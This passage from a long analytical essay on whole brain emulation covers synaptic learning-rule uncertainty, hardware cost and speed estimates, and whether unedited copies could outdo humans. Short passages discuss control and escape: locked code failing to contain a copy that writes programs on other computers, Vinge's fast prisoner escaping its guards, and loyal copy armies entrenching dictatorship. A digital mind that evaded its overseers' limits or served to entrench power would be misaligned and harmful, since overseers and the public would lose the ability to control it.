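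### Why the learning rules are the least known part

Simulation software can already handle several kinds of learning. *Plastic Arbor*, for example, describes a simulator that can run both STDP and a more detailed rule based on calcium inside the receiving neuron. The hard part is finding out which rule each synapse in a real brain follows.

Mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so researchers cannot compare the same brain before and after it learned something. They can follow small samples of synapses in living animals, at lower resolution. In *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, for example, researchers tracked inhibitory synapses in mice for two weeks.

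Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked synapses while mice learned and found that synapses in the same neurons followed two different rules. Synapses on branches near the cell body tended to strengthen when they were active at the same time as the neuron spiked, roughly as STDP predicts. Those on branches that reach towards the brain's surface tended to strengthen when their neighbours were active. When the team blocked the neurons' spikes, synapses near the cell body strengthened less, but those on the other branches were unaffected. A simulation that applied STDP to every synapse would therefore get the changes on those other branches wrong.

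Much of the evidence for STDP comes from brain slices in a dish. Inglebert and Debanne (2021), in *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, point out that most of these experiments used fluid with two to three times as much calcium as a living brain has. At one type of synapse in the hippocampus, the classic rule appeared at a calcium concentration of 3 millimolar. At 1.8 millimolar the synapses only weakened, whatever the order of the spikes, and at 1.3 they did not change at all. The natural level in young rodents is between 1.3 and 1.8. The classic rule returned when researchers paired the spikes more often or made the receiving neuron fire several times per pair. Signalling chemicals such as dopamine might also restore it in a living brain, so a simulation may need to track them too.

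The simple formula also fails when neurons fire quickly. Sjöström and Gerstner report that real synapses strengthen more at high rates, but the formula predicts that they strengthen less. Suppose the receiver fires 10 ms after the sender, and the pairs come 40 ms apart. Each sender spike then also comes 30 ms after the receiver's previous spike, which weakens the synapse. With Brian's numbers, this lowers the average gain per pair from 0.0061 to about 0.0043. A rule based on three spikes, two of them from the receiver, fits the experimental results better.

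*Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a different kind of learning, in which synapses in the hippocampus can strengthen after a single large electrical event in the receiving neuron, even if the input came seconds earlier or later. STDP, by contrast, works over tens of milliseconds and usually takes many repetitions.

*The diversity of the plasticitome* (Chou, Dudek and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the brain has no universal learning rule. In one study it reviews, the same pattern of spikes strengthened connections between two excitatory neurons but weakened connections from those neurons to a type of inhibitory cell. In another, diabetes turned strengthening into weakening in the area of cortex that responds to whisker touch. No atlas of learning rules exists yet, and the paper calls for one that covers different synapses, ages, behavioural states and diseases.

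Correct behaviour on a test is weak evidence that a simulation has the right rules, so trying out rules until the simulation behaves correctly may not replace this work. *Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* found families of very different rules that led to similar behaviour. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, two searches from the same starting point found different rules for the same memory task.

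This is less of a problem if the goal is any capable brain rather than a copy of Alice. *Memory by a thousand rules* used an automated search to find thousands of sets of rules that kept simulated networks stable. Nearly all of them also produced simple forms of memory, such as telling new inputs from familiar ones. A generic simulated human might therefore learn adequately with rules that differ from any real person's, although recognising a familiar input is much simpler than learning a profession.

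### A copy with slightly wrong rules

Small errors in a learning rule can have large effects, because the program applies the rule again and again. In the example above, $A_-$ is 5% larger than $A_+$. If two neurons each fire five times a second, with no relation between their spikes, the average change in strength per second is

$$5 \times 5 \times 0.02 \times (0.01 - 0.0105) = -0.00025$$

At that rate, a synapse that starts at 0.5 reaches zero in about 33 minutes. If the builders instead set $A_-$ to 0.0095, about a tenth too low, the same synapse would climb to its maximum of 1 in the same time. Real brains have other mechanisms that keep activity steady, and a good simulation would include them. With them, a small error would probably have a subtler effect than every synapse drifting to one extreme.

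Drugs and sleep loss suggest what a copy with slightly wrong rules might be like. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. Some antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events, and after a night without sleep, people retain less of what they learned the day before. Even a common variant of a single gene, COMT, seems to have a small effect on how people think. The copy might resemble a person on an unfamiliar drug that never wears off. It would have Alice's memories and manner at first, but might learn more slowly, form odd habits or become unusually anxious.

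Testing might not reveal errors in the learning rules for a long time. If the wiring and connection strengths were right, the copy would pass a conversational test on its first day, because it would still rely mostly on what Alice had learned. The errors would show up only as new memories accumulated, so builders would have to compare the copy with real people over months. They couldn't compare it with Alice herself if the scan had destroyed her brain.

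### Which uses need learning, and which need write access

Most ordinary work requires a simulated brain to learn, but the brain can learn without anyone editing it. Other uses do require editing, whether or not the brain can form lasting memories.

| Use | Lasting learning | Edits to code or brain data |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks from a saved state | Only for the briefing | No |
| A job that lasts for months | Yes | No |
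| Continuing one person's life | Yes | No |
| Experiments that silence chosen neurons | No | Yes |
| Cutting costs by deleting brain regions | No | Yes |
| Abilities that no amount of practice could give a human | Depends on the ability | Probably |

If someone locked a copy's simulator code and brain data against direct edits, the copy could therefore still do a job about as well as the person it came from, provided that its learning rules were right. The builders would almost certainly need write access to get those rules right, because the first version would contain mistakes, and fixing them would mean changing the simulator code or the values it uses. Some mistakes might take years to show up, so the builders would have a practical reason to leave the copy unlocked for a long time, even if the simulated person never had write access.

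## What it costs to run a whole human brain, and how fast it can go

A complete copy of a brain could do a human job without anyone editing its code, but running it at human speed would probably take around 40,000 of today's AI chips and cost around $80,000 an hour. All such figures are rough, mainly because nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second.

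### Counting the operations

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a moderately detailed human brain, in which each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Each synapse follows the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which its signalling resources run down when it is busy and refill afterwards. The simulation updates every neuron and synapse once per 0.1 ms of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second.

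The data files behind their report give a cost for each part:

| | Number in the brain | FLOP per update | FLOP per second, each | FLOP per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 345 | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 8 | 80,000 | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |

Simulating a whole human brain takes about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, and synapses account for 98% of that. Each synapse takes about 1/40 as much computation as a neuron, but there are about 2,000 times as many synapses.

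Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second with its ordinary circuits, so simulating this brain would take roughly 200,000 of them. Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, could supply half of that, about $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues make the task look easier by comparing it with Colossus's theoretical peak, which is above $10^{20}$ but relies on special circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers. Language models consist mostly of such multiplications, but a brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation would make little use of those circuits.

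### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of that arithmetic is unnecessary. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a typical synapse receives a spike in only one of its 10,000 updates per second. In the other 9,999, its resources are just refilling along a curve that the program could have calculated in advance.

An event-driven simulation skips those updates. It leaves the synapse alone until a spike arrives and then works out in one step what happened in the meantime. If $R$ is the fraction of the synapse's resources that is available, $\Delta t$ the time since the last spike and $\tau$ the time constant of recovery, then

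$$R(t+\Delta t) = 1 - \bigl(1 - R(t)\bigr)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Suppose a spike leaves a synapse with 60% of its resources, $\tau$ is half a second, and the next spike comes a second later. The synapse then has $1 - 0.4 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.95$ of its resources. The program finds this with one calculation instead of 10,000. Updating all of a synapse's variables this way takes about 100 FLOP per spike. At one spike a second, that is 800 times fewer than 80,000 FLOP.

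The computation for the whole brain falls less, by about 44-fold, to $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second. The synapses now need only $1.7 \times 10^{16}$, but the neurons still need $3.0 \times 10^{17}$, because a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's voltage changes continuously and the program can't easily skip ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven simulation reduces computation by several orders of magnitude even with these neurons, but by their own figure for each neuron, the reduction for a human brain can't exceed about 47-fold. They also warn that the benefit shrinks when many neurons fire at once, since the program then has to track a huge number of events.

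Even so, fewer than 5,000 H100s could now do the arithmetic.

### Why memory becomes the limit

A synapse needs no arithmetic between spikes, but the computer still has to store it. The detailed model needs about 16 bytes per synapse, so 170 trillion synapses take about 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes 34,000 chips, about seven times as many as the arithmetic does.

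Moving the data is also much easier in an event-driven simulation. If the program had to read every synapse 10,000 times a second, it would read 27 million terabytes per second. Each H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second, so this would take roughly nine million chips.

The 2.7-petabyte figure is for a simulation without long-term learning, because Zanichelli and colleagues left long-term plasticity out of their model. A simulation that learns must also store data such as the traces of recent spikes that spike-timing-dependent plasticity uses. This data needs little extra arithmetic but might double the memory to 32 bytes per synapse, or 5.4 petabytes in total. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that was among the largest in the world in 2024, has about that much fast memory.

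A rough estimate from 2026, worked out from these figures with an AI model's help, is that one copy that learns would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The arithmetic follows from the report's data, but the assumptions about learning and compression are guesses.

- The 40,000-chip figure assumes that the program stores many of its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which cuts the memory to about 3.5 petabytes.
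- The central figure of 20,000 chips and the low figure of 10,000 also assume that someone deletes many of the weaker synapses.

So only the high figure applies to a complete copy, and even that may be too low. Learning adds up many tiny changes, which 16-bit numbers could round away. If the variables for learning need 32 bits, the total is about 4.5 petabytes, which would take about 56,000 chips to hold.

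Schons separately estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take 20,000 chips, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about $10^{19}$ FLOP per second. The memory figure agrees well with the ones above, but the speed does not, because each chip would have to do $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, over seven times an H100's ordinary rate. The estimate seems to rely on event-driven methods, better chips, or peak speeds that a brain simulation would not reach.

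An actual program gives a better check. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. To fit in memory, the model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes. Most of this is ordinary memory, slower than an H100's.

They also found a way to avoid storing synapses. If a program creates the wiring with a random number generator, it can discard the synapses and regenerate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. According to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Eugene Izhikevich had regenerated the wiring at every step of an earlier brain simulation because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed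 to store its synapses.

This method makes human-scale simulations cheaper, but it works only for made-up brains with fixed synapses. It doesn't help emulate a real person's brain, because a random number generator won't reproduce the particular connections that hold, for example, their knowledge of tax law, and those connections change as the person learns.

### How fast a copy could run

To run a brain faster than real time, the chips must finish each 0.1 ms step in less than 0.1 ms. They also have to exchange spikes. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, explain that a neuron can't safely move on until it knows which spikes have reached it. Most large simulators handle this by making all their processors stop and synchronise again and again. In the simplest design they do so after every step, which leaves very little time at high speeds:

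| Speed relative to a human | Time available per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100 |
| 5× | 20 |
| 10× | 10 |
| 100× | 1 |
| 1,000× | 0.1 |

On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the network, so at 100 times human speed, each simulation step would end before the message arrived. At 1,000 times, even light could travel only 30 metres per step, and a machine with tens of thousands of chips fills a large hall.

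The arithmetic sets a tighter limit. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each has 4.3 million neurons, which need about 1.5 billion operations per step. That takes about 11 microseconds at the H100's 16-bit rate, but running at ten times human speed would allow only 10. The 2026 estimate is therefore about five times human speed, which leaves 9 microseconds per step for synapses and messages.

Five times human speed is probably too fast for a complete copy, because fetching synapses from memory takes time. For each spike, the program must read and rewrite about 64 bytes for every synapse the spike reaches. At one spike per neuron per second, that is 11 petabytes per second for the whole brain. In theory 40,000 H100s can move 120 petabytes per second, but chips usually reach only 10% to 30% of their peak when data is scattered across memory, as the synapses are. This leaves 12 to 36 petabytes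 per second, enough for one to three times human speed. If neurons fire more often, the copy would have to run more slowly.

Better software can loosen the limit on synchronisation. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so the chip that receives it often doesn't need it straight away. In the fly model the delay was 1.8 ms, or 18 steps of 0.1 ms. In the LineShine runs the delay averaged 76 steps but was sometimes only one. The program therefore sends the urgent spikes first and the others while it calculates.

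The OACM program instead lets its processors run for several steps without waiting, and it records each neuron's recent states. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its state when the spike should have arrived, recalculates from there, and sends corrections for any spikes that should not have happened. In simulations of a marmoset brain, this method and faster messaging together made OACM up to 1.4 times as fast as the program it was based on.

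An operator can also use more chips than the memory requires, so that each has less to do. When Feng and colleagues went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, their whole-brain model ran nearly four times as fast. But with a half-size brain, doubling from 9,216 to 18,432 nodes increased the speed by only about 50%, because the processors had too little work to do while messages travelled. So the smallest machine that can hold a complete copy could run at roughly one to three times human speed, and a bigger one could go faster, up to a point.

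### What the largest runs have achieved

Older writing about emulation often assumed that emulations would run at a hundred or a thousand times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes Hanson's prediction that their speeds would vary widely, so that some would live whole lifetimes while others began a single thought. Hanson reasoned that a copy running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but no more memory.

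So far, large simulations have been much slower than real brains:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, with detailed neurons | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 |
| Human scale, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |

The macaque figure comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), in which Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues used 32 graphics processors of a type older than the H100. The mouse figure comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), about a run that used more than 145,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

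The speed of the Fudan run depended on how often its simulated neurons fired. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives 65 seconds of computing per simulated second when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is therefore the slowest case.

Schons blames the slowness mainly on communication, since the processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from each other. They also had to wait for the slowest among them, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). The 2026 run on LineShine sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, only about 1% of the theoretical peak of its 18,432 nodes. The simulated synapses were fixed, because the team thought too little was known about plasticity to include it at that scale.

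Testing a copy's learning rules takes months of simulated life, so low speed would be a serious problem. At the Fudan run's best speed, a month of learning would take more than five years. At human speed and $80,000 an hour, a year-long test of one copy would cost $700 million.

### Carlsmith's much lower estimate

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough to do the brain's tasks by any method, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. His main method is based on the brain's mechanisms but includes only the detail a program would need to perform as well, and it gave a plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$.

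His central figure is 14,000 times lower than the compute needed for the detailed model with constant updates, but only about 320 times lower than that needed for the event-driven version. The synapses in the event-driven version need $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, which is within his range, so most of the remaining gap comes from the neurons. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the type in the fly model, needs only 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so 86 billion of them would need at most about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. It is still an open question whether neurons this simple are enough for a faithful copy.

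If Carlsmith is right, about 15 H100s, which together cost $30 an hour, can do enough arithmetic to match a human brain. But he assumes that memory and communication are not a problem, and for emulation they are the main problem. He also stresses that the right software may be very hard to create. Emulation is appealing because nobody would have to invent that software, but it requires a machine perhaps thousands of times larger.

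### Compared with human workers and current AI

A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. At $80,000 an hour to run, a complete copy would cost 400 times as much per hour of work at human speed, and over 130 times as much at three times human speed. With the low figure of 10,000 chips and the optimistic fivefold speed, an hour of the copy's work would still cost $4,000, or 20 times the professional's rate. The copy would presumably also need sleep, and the operator would pay for those hours unless they kept resetting the copy to a rested state.

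The gap with AI systems is far larger. A 2,000-word memo comes to about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Leading models typically cost $10 to $30 per million tokens in 2026, so writing the memo would cost less than ten cents. A simulated person who took three hours to write it would cost $240,000. An AI system may use many more tokens to research, plan and revise, but even a million tokens would cost at most $30.

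Someone who already had the hardware would face the same choice. Running one copy of a leading language model takes perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips needed to simulate one whole brain could instead run 2,500 to 5,000 copies.

In the argument's dilemma, an unedited copy of a brain is of little use because it is expensive and no better than a human. It would indeed be expensive, and the case for using it as a worker is even weaker than the argument implies, because current AI systems can already do much of the work that a simulated accountant would do.

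### What would change the comparison

Cheaper memory would help most, but memory has grown more slowly than processing power. NEC's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, had 10 terabytes of memory. Twenty years later, El Capitan has 540 times as much memory and over 42,000 times the processing power. If the price of running a copy fell as fast as memory grew over that period, it would take about 19 years to fall 400-fold and match the professional's wage. AI systems would presumably also get much cheaper in the meantime.

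Chips designed for spiking neurons might do better, since they are event-driven and can keep synapses close to the circuits that use them. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Simulating a human brain would take 75 of these machines to hold the neurons, but more than 1,300 to hold the synapses.

The computation required could be higher or lower depending on the level of detail. If each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of 5, the neurons alone would require $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, and arithmetic would again be the limit. Simpler neurons would need very little arithmetic but would barely reduce the number of chips, because the synapses would take up as much memory as before. Reducing memory use would require simplifying the synapses or leaving some out.

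Running many copies of the same person might also cost less per copy. A company can serve many users with one stored set of a language model's fixed connection strengths. Frozen copies of Alice could share much of their brain data in the same way, but each copy that learns would need its own data, at least for the synapses that had changed.

None of this matters much if the buyer needs a particular person and not just work done. Someone who wants to go on living as a simulation can't use a language model instead, however cheap, and neither can a laboratory that wants to test a drug on a simulated brain. These buyers would compare the price with what that brain is worth to them.

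## Whether a faithful copy can do more than a human

The argument's first claim is that a faithful copy has only human abilities. This seems right about how well a single copy thinks, but not about how much copies could get done. An operator could run a copy faster than a human brain, duplicate it after training, or restart it whenever it got tired, all without redesigning the simulated brain.

### The case for a ceiling

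Someone who builds a human-level AI by machine learning can probably build a more capable one the same way, for example by improving the learning algorithm. Emulation seems different because its aim is to match an existing brain. A better scan or a more detailed model only brings the copy closer to the original.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) concludes that brain emulation on its own will not lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+. His argument uses the idea of an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it would not produce geniuses. He also doubts that emulation is extendible, because beyond a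 certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems.

Chalmers still thinks that emulation could speed up the path to AI+. Emulated brains on fast hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ sooner than humans would, and people might modify the copies or learn from them how thinking works. In each case, the extra intelligence would have to come from a method other than emulation. He assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so he would not count a copy as more intelligent than its original even if it ran a million times faster.

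The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, draws a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that thinks very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog whose mind ran extremely fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, and a very fast human might likewise never work out what a better kind of mind would find easy.

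The dog example illustrates why speed does not turn one kind of mind into another. It is weaker evidence about how far sped-up humans could get, because humans, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build on it. Human brains have changed very little in the last five thousand years, but people have gone from the first writing to computers in that time. Nobody knows whether there are important problems that humans could never solve, no matter how many tried or for how long. If there are, unaltered copies could not solve them either.

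Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would find a way to escape within a few years of the prisoner's own time. Two of those years would be about a minute for the guards.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as Grace's summary, describes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves as it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Unaltered copies could in principle achieve the first two, but they have no direct route to the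 third because they think with the same circuits as their originals.

Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is an emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his claim that an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times human speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. But on the hardware estimates given earlier, the smallest machine that can hold a complete copy would run it at only one to three times human speed, so a four-year thesis would take at least 16 months.

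Writers disagree about whether enough speed would amount to a better mind. The AI researcher Shanahan (2012) reserves "AI+" for what nobody could get just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, is less strict. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be about as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than ours. He suggests that people can stipulate whether such a gain counts as intelligence.

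That seems fair for his example, but the example depends on extreme speed. Doing five years of work in one second means running about 160 million times faster than a human. At three times human speed, the same team would need 20 months for the thinking, and building the factories would take as long as before.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives a longer list of ways in which digital minds might outdo humans, and notes that many of them depend on how easy minds are to modify. Here is how the main ones would apply to a copy that nobody edits:

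| Advantage | Available without editing? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes | Quantity |
| Copying a whole mind | Yes | Quantity |
| No boredom or fatigue | Partly, by restarting from a rested state | Quantity, and steadier work |
| Perfect cooperation | Partly, if the original has suitable values | Quantity |
| Better communication | Slightly, since copies share the same concepts | Mostly quantity |
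| Sharing a single skill between different minds | No | Both |
| Something like a larger working memory | No | Quality |
| Better algorithms, or new parts specialised for one kind of problem | No | Quality |
| Freedom from human biases | Only as far as training can achieve it | Quality |

Almost everything that would make a copy think better requires changing its code, which supports the claim that a faithful copy can't exceed human ability. But the amount of thinking can also matter a great deal. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gets more than a month of extra thinking every year.

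### One engineer, a thousand copies

How much the extra quantity helps depends on the task. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 copies of a trained engineer and runs each at three times human speed. If a fraction $f$ of a project can be divided among $n$ copies, and each copy runs at $s$ times human speed, the project gets done faster by a factor of

$$\frac{s}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

With $s = 1$ this is Amdahl's law, a standard rule for how much extra processors speed up a program. It leaves out the time copies spend explaining things to each other, so it overestimates the gain.

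A project might take one human engineer 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Perhaps 99% of the work can be divided if it consists of checking thousands of separate drawings, but perhaps only half if it consists of designing a new kind of engine, where each decision depends on earlier ones.

| Share of the work that divides | Times faster than one human | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
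| 99% | 273 | 22 hours |
| 50% | 6 | 1,001 hours |

Increasing the number of copies from a thousand to a million would save the engine project only one more hour. Running the copies faster would save more time, but only on the thinking. If the project includes 1,000 hours of waiting for tests on a real prototype, the total rises to about 1,670 hours. At the prices estimated earlier, running all 1,000 copies would cost $80 million an hour.

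*Superintelligence 5* also compares a single fast mind with a group. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner. A single fast mind can therefore generally do at least as well as an equally powerful group. Groups of people may have an advantage because their members know different things and approach problems differently, but a thousand copies of the same engineer would mostly lack it.

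The operator could instead have each copy try a different design and keep the best. Suppose the engine needs an insight that the engineer has a one in a thousand chance of reaching in a month. If the copies' chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 copies would find it in a month of their own time is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. The true figure would probably be lower, since the copies start with the same memories and habits and would tend to reach the same dead ends. If the insight is completely beyond the engineer, no number of copies will find it, and only a better mind would help.

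The history of science offers some evidence of what many extra minds could do, but people interpret it very differently. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, calls human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, copying good scientists would be very valuable. But a commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted important advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so on this estimate the extra scientists added almost nothing.

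Other commenters replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that many people could do the first experiments, but that getting a publishable result a few years later was "insanely hard". Another reply was that a scientific community the size of the one in the 1700s could hardly keep up today's pace. That seems right, so the extra scientists must be adding something. Still, a thousand copies of one scientist would probably produce far less than a thousand times as much science.

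### Programs and other tools

People also exceed their natural abilities by building tools, and an unaltered copy could do this too. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Rubik's Cube. Many people can solve the puzzle by hand, but nobody can find the shortest solutions with the planning ability humans are born with. It took several computer scientists 30 years to find 20-move solutions. Without altering their own brains, they did basic mathematical research, wrote programs that searched in a way human brains do not, and ran them on a computer cluster.

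A copy with locked code could still write the same programs, because a program on another computer is separate from the copy's simulator code and brain data. Writing programs would make the copy qualitatively more capable, which extra speed or more copies would not, because the copy and its program together can solve problems that no unaided human can. So anyone who relies on locked code to limit what a copy can do would also have to control which computers it can use.

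Tools would not give the copy much advantage over ordinary people, though. A human engineer can use the same program, and an unaltered copy would still have to read the output through its simulated eyes. Running fast would even make tools more frustrating, since a one-minute program would seem to take almost 17 hours to a copy running at 1,000 times human speed. The claim that a copy has only human abilities is therefore true if it means the abilities of humans with computers, but nobody knows the limits of those abilities.

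### Hanson's economy of nearly unmodified copies

The most detailed case that emulations could be useful without redesign is Hanson (2016), *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise an em usefully, apart from a limited set of tweaks. In an email exchange in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson compares the brain to badly organised, decades-old financial software of which only the compiled code survives. Extracting a general design from it would be very hard.

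In Hanson's economy, ems outcompete humans mainly because employers can copy them. An employer can train one em for a job and then make a million trained copies. A human takes about two decades to raise and educate, and Sotala cites an estimate that the first 18 years cost American parents $216,000 to $252,000. Copying makes expensive training worthwhile, though it does not improve the skill itself. If running one copy for a year costs $700 million, the price given earlier, a year's training spread over 1,000 copies would cost $700,000 per copy.

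Employers can also choose whom to copy. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a company with a thousand openings for programmers finds one very smart, hard-working person and copies her a thousand times. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, who would be roughly as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists are today. This would make the average worker far better, though no copy would be better than the best human. Copying could still matter a lot in fields that depend on a few outstanding people, because no team has ever had a thousand engineers as good as the best in the world.

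"Spurs", copies that start the day rested, do a short task and then end or retire, do most of the work in this economy. Hanson estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, about what an employer would save by paying only for the 8 to 12 hours in every 24 that an em would otherwise work. Avoiding tiredness during the working day matters less. According to figures Slate Star Codex quotes from the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so a six-minute break restores the roughly 6% lost in an hour of work.

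Hanson predicts that the em economy would double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as other machines. He says that the ems' speed should not add much to growth. Cold Takes, a blog that takes much of its picture of digital people from Hanson's book, similarly attributes the most dramatic consequences to duplicating minds and controlling their surroundings, neither of which requires minds cleverer than human ones.

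Hanson thinks minds become less flexible as they gain experience, so ems would stop being competitive after a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, the typical speed in the book, three centuries pass in less than four months. An employer could go back to a younger saved copy, but that copy would not have learned anything since it was saved.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objects that the book tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are. His objection matters for whether the em economy would be good, but much less for whether ems could do the work, because an em that behaved like a good engineer would be as useful to an employer whether or not it was conscious.

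A more relevant objection is that ems would not stay unmodified for long. Hanson's scenario includes about 1,000 useful mind tweaks by the time wages collapse. Slate Star Codex predicts that competition would push this much further, for example through the equivalent of stimulants aimed at particular parts of the brain, or through employers controlling their workers' sense of reward. So the book is good evidence that unedited copies could be useful, but weaker evidence that employers would leave them that way.

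The timing assumption has fared worst. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived. He based this partly on conversations with AI experts, who typically said their fields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years. He concluded, as quoted in Gizmodo, that machines would need two to four centuries to match humans at most tasks. Slate Star Codex objected in 2016 that surveys of researchers gave much shorter estimates, typically less than 50 years, and the objection has held up well. AI systems already do much of the work that Hanson expected ems to do, while nobody has emulated even a fly. Unmodified copies could be economically useful if there were no cheaper AI, but it now seems likely that there will be by the time anyone builds them.

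### Copies that cooperate

Copies might also get more done by working together unusually well, but Sotala warns against assuming that they would. In large groups, each member has a reason to leave the work to others, because a single contribution makes little difference. Copying a person does not remove that problem, since the copies of a selfish engineer would also be selfish.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of the right people would do much better than a human. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Members would agree to be deleted after a short task, which would free the hardware for a fresh copy saved at peak performance and keep the members' values from drifting apart. Because all the copies start from the same saved state,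 extensive tests of a few would show how loyal the rest were likely to be.

Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But Shulman acknowledges that the survey did not ask about a case in which someone is deleted while other copies carry on.

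If superorganisms were possible, they could be powerful and dangerous even if they were no smarter than humans. A government could staff its whole army and police with copies that never changed their minds, which could make a dictatorship permanent. Shulman also suggests a possible benefit, which is that rival countries could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side trusted.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are often hard to maintain and that people with the same values can still coordinate badly. Teams and firms usually share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that the difficulty rises with size. Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same gains. An em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware, without being devoted to a group.

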